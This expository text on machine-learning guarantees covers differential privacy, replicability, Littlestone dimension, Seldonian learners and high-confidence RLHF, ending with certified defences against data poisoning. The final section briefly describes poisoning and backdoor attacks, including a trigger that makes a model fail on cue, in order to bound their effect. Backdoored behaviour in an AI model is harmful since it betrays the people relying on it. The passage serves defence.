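The exponential mechanism is a private alternative. It gives each candidate in a fixed list a score q, here the number of training records that a cut-off labels correctly, and picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(εq/2). For ε = 1, each additional correct record makes a cut-off 1.65 times as likely. Changing one record alters each score by at most 1, so the choice is private with δ = 0. For ε = 1 and the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, …, 1, the chosen cut-off labels at most 15 fewer records correctly than the best one with probability 95%, a loss of 1.5% if there are 1,000 records. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 152 records, or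 15%. The general bound is (2/ε) · ln(number of candidates / failure probability), which grows slowly with the length of the list but gives no guarantee for an infinite list.

### Private SGD

A neural network has far too many possible models to score one by one. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) instead makes each training step private:

1. Include each record in the batch independently, with a small fixed probability.
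2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. Add up the shrunken gradients. To each coordinate of the sum, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and take an ordinary SGD step with the result.
5. Record how much privacy the step has used up, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

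In the earlier example with one parameter, the record x = 2, y = 3 had the gradient −4. If C = 1, it contributes −1. Adding or removing any record changes the sum by at most C, and noise of size σC makes such a change hard to detect. The standard method adds this noise before dividing by the batch size, but the formula in *LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on auditing the privacy of language models, adds it after. For a batch of 500, this is 500 times as much noise as in the standard method with the same σ.

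The last stage, privacy accounting, determines the ε that developers can claim. If each of 100,000 training steps is private with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0, adding the ε values gives a total of 100. But what one step reveals about a record is often offset by misleading information from another. The advanced composition theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan takes this into account and gives a total ε of about 2.2 for the same steps, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Current software computes tighter totals numerically. The result holds only if the program draws its batches the way the calculation assumes.

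The best-documented large example is a billion-parameter language model from Google, described in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Google trained it privately from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The noise multiplier was 0.61, so the noise is smaller than the largest contribution of one sequence. Much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens fills about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence has only about a 1-in-25,000 chance of entering a given batch.

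The guarantee is also narrow, since it protects one sequence rather than one person or document. For a text that fills five sequences, it weakens to ε = 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000. If training used all 13 billion sequences, δ is slightly above 1/n instead of far below it. A δ that large would permit the sudden leak of a whole record, although Gaussian noise doesn't cause such leaks.

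The cost in accuracy is large:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B, private | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that their private model, VaultGemma, is comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 may be due to Gemma 3's newer design, since VaultGemma follows the recipe of Gemma 2. But VaultGemma showed no memorisation when they prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some training text.

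Private fine-tuning is less demanding than private training from scratch, but it also reduces accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model sorted news articles by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 77% with ε = 8 and 75% with ε = 3. When it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 80% to 48% with ε = 8 and 46% with ε = 3, where guessing among the three answers gives 33%. The much weaker guarantee, ε = 8, recovered only about two percentage points on each task. Private fine-tuning also does not protect the text on which developers first trained the model.

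### Replicability

Privacy limits the effect of one record, but another group that repeats a study replaces all of them. Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell defined a guarantee for this case in *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022). A learner is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution P,

Pr(A(D₁; r) = A(D₂; r)) ≥ 1 − ρ

where D₁ and D₂ are independent datasets of n records from P, and both runs use the same random bits r. The first group publishes its program and r, and the second runs the program on its own data. If the models differ, either something unlikely happened or one group did not do what it reported.

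Replicability implies generalisation too. The first group's model does not depend on the second group's data, so those data are a fair test set for it. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the second group gets the same model by training on those data, so the second group's training error is effectively a test error.

On continuous data, the threshold learner is as far from replicable as possible, because two fresh datasets never have the same largest positive point. Rounding the cut-off down to a multiple of 0.05 helps. If protein levels are uniform and each run has 1,000 records, two runs then usually return the same number. But if t = 0.6007, the largest positive point falls below 0.60 in about half of all runs, so the learner returns 0.55 in those runs and 0.60 in the rest, and two runs agree only about half the time.

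Placing the grid at random solves this problem. The shared bits determine a shift u between 0 and 0.05, and the learner rounds down to the nearest point of the grid u, u + 0.05, u + 0.10 and so on, or to 0 if there is none. Two runs disagree only if a grid point falls between their unrounded cut-offs. With 1,000 uniform records, these cut-offs are 0.001 apart on average, so the probability of disagreement is about 0.001/0.05, or 2%, whatever t is. Rounding increases the error by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Since the learner always rounds down, it still never returns a cut-off above t.

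This learner is replicable on uniform data but not private. If the two largest positive points in a dataset are 0.35 and 0.52, a grid point always lies between them, so removing 0.52 always changes the output. Such a dataset is very unlikely with 1,000 uniform records, but privacy must hold for every dataset.

Replicability also depends on how a program uses its random bits. Suppose a programmer adds the sum of the training points to u before placing the grid, and uses the remainder after division by 0.05 as the shift. The shift is still uniform for each dataset, so the distribution of returned models does not change. But two runs with the same bits on different datasets now have unrelated grids and almost never return the same model. Kalavasis and colleagues stress this difference from privacy, which depends only on the distribution of models for each dataset.

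### Why no rounding works for every distribution

The grid suited uniform data. Suppose instead that a specialist clinic sees only borderline patients, with levels spread evenly between 0.5999 and 0.6001, and t is again 0.60. A grid of width 0.05 then nearly always puts the cut-off below every patient. Two runs still agree, but on a model that mislabels every patient who has the disease, half of those at the clinic. A grid of width 0.00001 would be fine enough for this clinic, but two runs using it on uniform data would almost always disagree.

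A learner could try to choose the width from its data, but it would have to make that choice replicably or privately as well. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) proved that a private learner cannot overcome this difficulty in general. Suppose the points can take N different values, and a learner with ε = 0.1 and δ of order 1/(n² log n) has an error of at most 1/16 with probability at least 15/16, for every cut-off and distribution. Then n must be at least of order log* N, the number of times one must apply the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less.

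Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. By Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, there is a large set of values on which the learner behaves simply. For datasets from this set, the probability that the model labels x positive depends almost only on how many training points lie below x.
2. An accurate learner must give some values a probability of at most 1/3 and others at least 2/3. With n training points, the probability must therefore jump by an amount of order 1/n at one of them.
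3. Move that training point about in a wide gap between its neighbours. The jump moves with it, so the distribution of models contains information about where the point is.
4. All these datasets differ in one record, so privacy keeps their distributions close together. This limits the number of possible positions to about 2 to the power n², apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.
5. If N were too large for n, the set from the first step would contain more positions than that.

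The function log* grows extremely slowly: it is 4 for N = 65,536 and 5 for the number of values a 64-bit number can take. The lower bound therefore matters little on a computer. But log* N grows without limit as N increases, so no private learner exists for thresholds on an infinite set of values, although 59 records are enough to PAC-learn them without privacy, with 5% error and 95% confidence. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) extended the result to larger values of δ, up to a constant divided by n, so a slightly less strict δ would not make private learning possible.

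### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension, which separates the classes that have private learners from those that do not, first arose in the study of learners that face an opponent. The definition uses binary trees with a point at each branching, where one branch stands for a positive label and the other for a negative label. A class shatters such a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some model in the class gives exactly the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of a complete tree that the class shatters.

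For cut-offs between 0 and 1, the tree can have 0.5 at the top, 0.25 and 0.75 below it, and so on, halving the intervals at each level. However deep the tree is, every path has a cut-off that fits it, so the dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. An opponent can use the same tree to force unlimited mistakes, as in the earlier discussion of regret. For the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, …, 1, the dimension is 6.

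A class of models with two labels has a PAC learner that is (ε, δ)-private, for a small constant ε and a negligible δ, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon and colleagues proved that a finite dimension is necessary, and in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), Bun, Livni and Moran proved that it is sufficient. The same classes can be learned online with low regret, although online learning does not involve privacy. If δ must be 0, the condition is stricter, and some classes of Littlestone dimension 2 have no private learner.

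The theorem establishes whether a class can be learned privately, but not how many records this takes. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the first general learner needed a number of records that was doubly exponential in d. Later work reduced this to about d⁶ and then d⁵, and Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced it to the order of d log d, for a fixed error, confidence and level of privacy. They adapted the exponential mechanism to lists of candidates that depend on the data. Changing one record can remove candidates from the list, and a bonus for simpler candidates keeps the total probability of those that disappear below δ. They do not claim that the method runs in reasonable time.

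For some classes, d log d records is nearly the best possible, because the VC dimension, v, equals d. For others it may be far more than necessary, since the best general lower bound is only of order v + log* d. Dharangutte and Sanyal found classes with the same v and d whose private learners need different numbers of records, so no formula in v and d alone can be exact. The numbers differ because separate difficulties add up. A box in k dimensions has edges in every dimension, and learning one privately on a grid with N values per dimension takes at least on the order of k · log* N records, up from an earlier bound of k + log* N. It is not known whether a polynomial in v and log* d is always enough.

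### Global stability

Replicability requires both groups to use the same random bits. They may not be able to do so, for example because nobody recorded the bits. In proving their half of the theorem, Bun, Livni and Moran used a guarantee without shared bits. A learner is η-globally stable if for every distribution P there is a model h such that

Pr(A(D; r) = h) ≥ η

with the probability over both the dataset and the random bits. If this holds, two entirely separate runs return the same model with probability at least η². Conversely, if two runs agree with probability at least η for every P, some model has probability at least η. If the learner chooses from a finite class F, some model must appear in at least a share 1/|F| of runs, so η is never below 1/|F|.

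For any task in which different distributions need different models, η cannot exceed 1/2. Suppose η were above 1/2, and change P gradually from a distribution that needs one model to a distribution that needs another. At every stage, one model would have a probability above 1/2 of being the output. Because all the probabilities change continuously, this would have to be the same model throughout, but no single model suits both distributions. With the fixed grid, the more common output changes from 0.55 to 0.60 as t rises past 0.6007, where each has a probability of one half. A random grid avoids the problem because, for any given t, few grids have a point just below it.

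Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, showed that the limit is often much lower. For a given class, let L be the smallest number for which some learner nearly always returns a model from a list of L accurate models, with the list fixed for each P. The best possible η for the class is always 1/L. For cut-offs on a finite set of values, a list of two is enough. For a class of VC dimension 100, the list needs at least 100 models, so η is at most 1%. More data cannot raise this limit, although it can bring the agreement between replicable runs as close to 100% as desired.

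Two runs can agree more often if they share a few random bits. Hopkins and Moran (2025) proved in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that the number of shared bits needed for two runs to agree more than half the time is log₂(1/η), to within one bit, where η is the best possible global stability. Agreement with probability 1 − ρ takes about log₂(1/ρ) more bits. For cut-offs on a finite set of values, 8 bits are enough for 99% agreement.

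### Converting one guarantee into another

Finite Littlestone dimension is also the condition for a class to have a globally stable learner. It is necessary for a replicable learner as well, because anyone with a replicable learner can build a private one. Bun and colleagues describe the construction:

1. Split the data into batches, about log(1/δ)/ε of them.
2. Run the replicable learner on every batch with the same random bits. Most runs return the same model.
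3. Pick the most common model with a private voting procedure. Each record is in only one batch, so it can change only one vote.

With the random grid and uniform data, most batches of 1,000 records return the same cut-off, and the vote makes the result private. The vote protects every record whatever the data, but it may not find a useful cut-off if the batches disagree.

Going from privacy to replicability is harder. Two fresh datasets differ in nearly every record, so a private learner with a constant ε may give very different distributions of models on them. Bun and colleagues first reduce ε to about 1/√n, which is small enough because the effects of many random changes partly cancel. Because of this reduction, a private learner that uses n records becomes a replicable one that uses roughly n², for example a million instead of a thousand. The two runs then have similar distributions but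 may still draw different models from them. To coordinate the draws, both runs use the shared bits to generate the same sequence of random models, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. Each run returns the first model whose number is below the probability that its own distribution gives to that model. When the distributions are similar, both runs usually return the same model. The method needs a finite set of possible models, and the search can take impractically long.

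Both drawbacks are sometimes unavoidable. Estimating the biases of d coins takes about √d records privately but about d replicably, which is a quadratic increase. Bun and colleagues also give a task that is easy to do privately but hard to do replicably. The program receives many random encryptions of one secret bit and must return any encryption of that bit. A private program picks one of them and re-encrypts it at random. An efficient replicable program would always return one particular encryption for 0 and another for 1, so anyone could use it to read secret bits, which would break the encryption. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the equivalence also holds for PAC learning on infinite domains, but their proof does not give an algorithm that can be run.

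The encryption task is artificial, and for ordinary learning problems the two guarantees may be closer. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain bits of its input is odd. Efficient private learners for parities had existed for years, but the known efficient replicable learners worked only for special distributions. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gave the first efficient replicable learner that works for every distribution, provided that some parity function fits the labels. The algorithm counts the support in the data for each candidate set of inputs and keeps the sets whose counts exceed a random threshold. As with the random grid, two runs disagree only if the shared threshold falls between their counts for the same set.

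Even for finite classes, requiring two runs to return identical models increases the amount of data needed. An ordinary learner needs a number of records proportional to ln|F|. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) constructs classes that contain a perfect model but for which a replicable learner needs about (ln|F|)^(3/2) records. Without a perfect model, it can need about (ln|F|)². If ln|F| is 100, these are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Much of the increase comes from requiring the models to be identical rather than similar. Two plain threshold learners with 1,000 uniform records each never return the same cut-off, but on average they disagree about only one new patient in a thousand. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) studies weaker requirements, such as that two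 runs usually agree on any one given input. Larsen and colleagues report that the number of records needed for that requirement is only proportional to the VC dimension.

The guarantees also differ when someone runs several analyses. Suppose each of k analyses is replicable with n records, and all k results together must be replicable. *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) showed that about nk records suffice, apart from logarithmic factors, if the analyst fixes all k tasks in advance. If later tasks may depend on earlier results, some problems need about nk². For n = 1,000 and k = 20, that is about 400,000 records instead of 20,000. When the tasks are fixed, the program can coordinate its random choices so that the rare disagreements between groups tend to occur together. An analyst who picks each task after seeing the previous result has to commit to each answer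 separately, and each answer adds a chance of disagreement. Differential privacy has no such gap, because the advanced composition theorem holds whether or not the analyst chose the tasks in advance.

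## Learners that must return an acceptable model or none

Privacy and replicability are defined by comparing training runs, and do not restrict what the returned model does. A learner that always returns the cut-off 0 is perfectly private and replicable, but its model labels almost every patient healthy. To limit harm, one can instead require that the learner rarely return a harmful model, and let it return nothing when the data are insufficient.

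Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a framework for designing learning algorithms on this idea. The user supplies a function g that measures a model's undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a model is acceptable if g is at most 0. If at most 10% of diagnoses may be wrong, for example, g is the model's error minus 0.1. The user also chooses δ, the permitted probability of failure. The designer must supply a learner A that satisfies

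Pr(g(A(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over datasets, not over new cases for one model. D here includes any random bits. The output "no solution found" counts as acceptable. A user may impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ. Thomas and colleagues call a learner that meets its constraints "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*.

### Why the constraint applies to algorithms

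Machine learning algorithms usually search for the model that maximises some objective, whereas in the new framework the designer looks for the best algorithm that satisfies the constraints. Thomas and colleagues considered two ways of constraining the models directly and rejected both. The first would require each eligible model to be acceptable with probability 1 − δ. But, as with Neyman's intervals, this probability is 0 or 1 for any fixed model, and the user doesn't know which. The second would make a model eligible whenever the data support it with confidence 1 − δ. This fails when there are many models to choose from. If each of N unacceptable models has a probability δ of looking acceptable, the probability that the learner returns one of them can be as high as Nδ, up to a maximum of 1.

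The framework also changes who has to prevent the harm. In the usual approach, a user who wants less harm adds a penalty to the loss and must choose its weight λ. The right weight depends on the data, and finding it takes statistical skill. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page where the same researchers explain the framework to non-specialists, argues that users should not have this burden. When a system misbehaves, the researchers would ask how its designers could have enabled the user to prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

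The framework only requires the user to recognise harm. A doctor might mark the days when a patient's blood sugar fell too low, without knowing which insulin pump settings cause this. An admissions officer might type a formula that limits the difference between men's and women's false negative rates to 0.1. The user still has to choose g and δ well and supply data from the right population.

### The safety test

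Thomas and colleagues' learners for regression and classification work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts, containing 20% and 80% of the records.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate model that performs well and is likely to pass the test.
3. On the second part, measure the candidate's harm and compute an upper bound on its true harm. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
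4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

For harms between 0 and 1 and m held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

measured harm + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

With 1,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.039. Suppose the limit is 0.10. A candidate with a measured harm of 0.05 passes, because its bound is 0.089. A candidate with a measured harm of 0.07 fails, because its bound is 0.109, although its true harm may well be below 0.10.

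The learner breaks the user's limit only if the candidate is unacceptable and its bound is still within the limit. The held-out cases were not used to choose the candidate, so for any unacceptable candidate the probability of this is at most δ. As with forward-validation, the proof uses nothing else about the candidate, so the second step can use any learner.

If a true cut-off exists, the threshold learner needs no test, because 29 records are enough to keep its error below 10% in 95% of runs. But if patients have the disease only when their protein level is between 0.40 and 0.60, its error is about 40%. Suppose a clinic trains the learner on 250 patients and tests the resulting candidate on another 1,000. In the first case, with uniform levels, the candidate's error is typically about 0.4% and it nearly always passes. In the second case, the test almost certainly rejects it. The combined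 learner therefore meets the limit for every distribution, but it sometimes returns no model.

### Quasi-Seldonian learners

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the cases are independent and the harm has a known range, so its bound is very cautious. A candidate whose true harm is just over 0.10 would pass the test above about once in 130,000 attempts, although δ allows one in 20. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound by using the measured spread of the harm and treating the average harm as normally distributed. For the candidate with a measured harm of 0.07, the t-test adds 0.013 instead of 0.039, so the candidate passes.

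Thomas and colleagues call a learner quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions such as this one. In a synthetic regression problem, their Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its failure rate was still below δ.

For rare harms, the assumption of normality can be badly wrong. Suppose the limit is one harmful case in 10,000, and the candidate causes one in 2,000. A sample of 1,000 held-out cases has a 61% chance of containing no harmful cases. The measured harm rate and its spread are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the candidate passes. The test therefore wrongly accepts this candidate 61% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

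### Predicting students' grades

For their main regression experiment, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women. They limited this gap to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

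| Method | Gap in average error, in grade points |
|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A penalty with λ set to 1 also brought the gap between men and women below the limit, but a λ of 0.1 would have barely reduced it. The quasi-Seldonian learner always returned a model, though its predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

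These figures are weak evidence about the failure probability because each of the 43,303 runs trained on all students but one, so they used almost the same dataset. In a better test of the guarantee, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training sets of each size and predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Their learners' failure rates stayed below 5% for every definition and size. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded 5% for at least one definition. Neither was designed for all five, but both often failed on small datasets even under the definitions they were designed for. The Seldonian learners lost some accuracy in exchange for their reliability, and they often returned no model when data were scarce.

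### High-confidence policy improvement

The framework grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which returns a new policy only if its performance reaches a chosen level with probability at least 1 − δ. They developed it for choosing web advertisements, where a worse policy loses revenue. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the first public version of the framework, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and to harms other than poor performance.

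The safety test has to use records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the records. Suppose the old policy showed each of two advertisements to half the visitors, and the new one would show the first to 90% and the second to 10%. Each visit with the first advertisement then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each visit with the second counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The average of the weighted clicks over all visits is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's click rate.

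The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so after ten decisions their product can reach 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible value. With 1,000 recorded sequences, the margin for an outcome between 0 and 1 would be about 14, so the test could never pass.

Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem in their insulin experiment by treating a whole day as one decision. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a common formula for the dose is

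(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The parameters CF and CR have to suit the individual. In the experiment, a physician proposed a range for each, and every simulated day uses a random pair from these ranges. The learner may recommend one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original size. It estimates how a region would perform by essentially averaging the results of the days whose settings fell inside that region.

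The objective penalised both high and low blood sugar. The constraint was that the new region must not increase low blood sugar, weighted by severity, with δ = 0.05. This learner doesn't split its data, because all 27 candidates are fixed in advance. It tests them all on the same days and divides δ by 28, for the 27 candidates and the estimate for the original ranges, so that their failure probabilities add up to no more than 5%. The learner is quasi-Seldonian because it uses t-tests.

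The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal trials. In 200 trials with one simulated adult, the learner never recommended a region that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes recommended a change after one month of data and always did so after about five months. Without the constraint, the same learner often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, although its objective penalised this.

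With about 75 days of data or more, the unconstrained learner was also safe in at least 95% of trials. The constrained learner began to recommend changes frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee added little delay. Failure rates were well below 5% when the experiment was repeated on all ten adults in the simulator. Thomas and colleagues stress that neither learner is ready for patients.

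### Satisfying the definition by refusing

A learner that always returns "no solution found" is Seldonian for every g and every δ. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the designer's objective should assign almost no value to such a learner, which gives a reason to look for a better one. But the guarantee includes only the constraint, so a user who knows only that a learner is Seldonian can't tell how often it will return a model.

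A fuller specification would also require the learner to return a model with some minimum probability whenever its candidate is well below the limit. For the Hoeffding test with 1,000 held-out cases and a limit of 0.10, a candidate with a true harm of 0.05 passes about 95% of the time. A candidate with a true harm of 0.07 is also acceptable, but it passes only about 15% of the time with 1,000 cases and nearly always with 10,000. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether their general learner always finds a model given enough data, when some model is below the limit by a fixed margin.

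Refusals also make δ easy to misread. It limits the share of all runs, including refusals, that return an unacceptable model, so the share of returned models that are unacceptable can be much higher. Suppose a learner's candidates are always unacceptable and 4% of them pass the test by luck. The learner returns nothing in the other 96% of runs, so it meets its guarantee for δ = 0.05, but every model it returns is unacceptable. If a learner usually refuses, passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than the 95% guarantee suggests.

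The definition also treats refusal as harmless. This is reasonable in the insulin experiment, where the patient keeps the physician's proposed settings if the algorithm returns no solution. But a newly diagnosed patient with no settings needs some dose, and "no solution found" doesn't provide one. Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not work when someone has to make a decision regardless.

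### Harms and populations that the test leaves out

In the insulin experiment, time with high blood sugar often rose, because g covered only low blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues changed g to time with high blood sugar, the learner returned nothing in any trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 regions either increased high blood sugar or did worse on the overall objective, but someone first had to think of constraining high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not address harms the user never considered.

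The test also applies only to the population that supplied the data. With 10,000 held-out cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold model with an error of 8% would nearly always pass, but it is wrong about every patient at the hospital that sees only borderline patients. A user who knows that no kind of case will become more than twice as common can allow for such a change by halving the limit to 5%. With 1,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, a candidate then passes only if at most 11 cases are harmful. Thomas and colleagues left guarantees for changing populations to future work.

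### Repeated attempts

An engineer whose candidate fails the test will be tempted to adjust it and try again. Thomas and colleagues note that if a Seldonian learner is run k times, the probability of getting at least one unacceptable model can be as high as kδ. With 20 runs and δ = 0.05, that bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

If the engineer fixes the number of attempts in advance, dividing δ by that number restores the guarantee. For 20 attempts on 1,000 held-out cases, this raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.055. Under a limit of 0.10, a model's measured harm must then be at most 0.045 to pass, instead of 0.061.

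This correction works even when all attempts use the same held-out cases, provided that the engineer learns only that each candidate failed and stops at the first one that passes. If she also sees each candidate's measured harm, she can adapt later candidates to chance patterns in the held-out data, and the proof no longer applies. Thomas and colleagues mention two possible remedies. The reusable holdout limits what repeated tests reveal about the held-out data, and confidence sequences give bounds that hold at every moment as data arrive.

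### Language models and related guarantees

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method trains two scoring models on human comparisons of responses, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It then adjusts the language model to increase the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit stricter than the one used in the final test. The limit is stricter because repeated evaluation on the same prompts makes candidates look safer than they are. The method returns the adjusted model only if it passes the final test, a t-test on held-out prompts.

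With δ = 0.1, they ran 30 trials on the smallest model and found no failures. At 95% confidence, that is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%, so it only just supports the guarantee, which allows 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject a bad one. In another experiment, they ran the method once at each of five cost limits, and it met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of reward and cost models but no final test, missed the two strictest limits.

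The theorem assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. This makes the method quasi-Seldonian by the standard Thomas and colleagues set in 2019. They warned against dropping the "quasi" just because normality is stated as a condition. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality when costs are bounded. Both versions assume that the distribution of users' prompts stays the same, but people who want harmful answers may rephrase their requests until they get them.

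The choice of g is a larger problem. It measures the average score from a learned cost model, so the guarantee covers harm only as far as that model detects it. Costs can also be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5, and the language model meets a limit of 0.

*SMC-ES* (2026) limits how often harm occurs rather than the average amount of harm. Its method searches for a control policy and declares a minimum reward for it. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that the policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than the declared reward in a scenario is at most ε. Under this requirement, good results in most scenarios can't compensate for violations in more than a fraction ε of scenarios.

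*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises a different objection, that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained. The framework cannot make such a model safer, but a buyer with fresh data can still use its safety test to accept or reject the model, because the proof behind the test doesn't depend on where the model came from.

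## Bounding every model that altered training data could produce

The proof behind the safety test assumes that the records are genuine draws from the right population. Developers who collect data from websites, users or paid annotators can't be sure of this, because someone may have deliberately added or altered records, which is called data poisoning. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model useless, while a targeted attack is meant to change its output on particular inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to fail only when a trigger appears. For example, a lane-detection system might misread the markings whenever a traffic cone is in view.

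One wrong label can raise the threshold learner's cut-off above t, as in the earlier example of the clerk. If a record at 1.0 is wrongly labelled positive, the model diagnoses the disease in everyone. If t = 0.60 and levels are uniformly distributed, its error is 40%. Adding a million correct records would not reduce this error, because the largest positive point would still be 1.0.

### What has to hold, and for which datasets

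Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, state what a defender would like to prove. Let T(D) be the set of all datasets that the allowed changes can produce from D, including D itself, and let φ be a property of models. The requirement is

for all D′ in T(D): φ(A(D′; r))

This requires every model the learner can return to satisfy φ, but only for datasets close to D. Each new dataset therefore needs a new proof, whereas uniform stability and differential privacy cover all datasets.

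Sosnin and colleagues mainly take φ to be one of two properties of a prediction. The prediction for an input x is certified stable if every model in question gives x the same label, and certified correct if that label is also the true one. A stable prediction can be wrong, since the model trained on the unaltered data may already mislabel x.

They consider three kinds of change. An attacker may edit up to n records within fixed limits, remove up to n records, or replace up to n records with arbitrary new ones. For the threshold learner and the earlier five records (positive at 0.15, 0.35 and 0.52, negative at 0.71 and 0.90), it is easy to work out every cut-off that one change can produce:

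| Allowed change | Possible cut-offs | Stable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move one level by at most 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.57 | positive up to 0.47, negative above 0.57 |
| Remove one record | 0.35 or 0.52 | positive up to 0.35, negative above 0.52 |
| Replace one record | 0.35 to 1 | positive up to 0.35 |

So even a learner that one record can ruin makes some stable predictions. An attacker who replaces a single record cannot change the diagnosis of a patient with a level of 0.30.

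If the developers' dataset D may already have been altered, T(D) has to contain the clean dataset. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who may have contributed ten unknown records. T(D) then contains every dataset that results from removing ten records from D, and a stable prediction would have been the same without the attacker. The proof relies on the assumption of ten records, so it guarantees nothing if the attacker contributed eleven.

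### Following all the training runs at once

Retraining on every allowed dataset is rarely possible. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to remove ten records from 1,000, and if a label can move by any amount up to 0.5, the number of datasets is infinite. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) instead computes an enclosure, a set of parameter values that contains every model the allowed datasets could produce. In its simplest form the enclosure is a box, with one interval for each parameter. The method runs alongside SGD:

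1. Start with the box that contains only the starting parameters θ₀.
2. For each record in the current batch, bound the network's output for all parameters in the box and all allowed edits to the record. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 1.9 and 2.1, their product lies between 1.71 and 2.31.
3. Work backwards through the network in the same way to get a lower and an upper bound on each record's gradient.
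4. Combine these into bounds G_low and G_high on the batch's average gradient, assuming that the attacker alters the n records that matter most.
5. Update each parameter's interval. With the learning rate η, the new lower end is the old lower end minus η·G_high, and the new upper end is the old upper end minus η·G_low.
6. After the last step, bound the model's scores on x for all parameters in the final box. The prediction is stable if the lowest possible score for its label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

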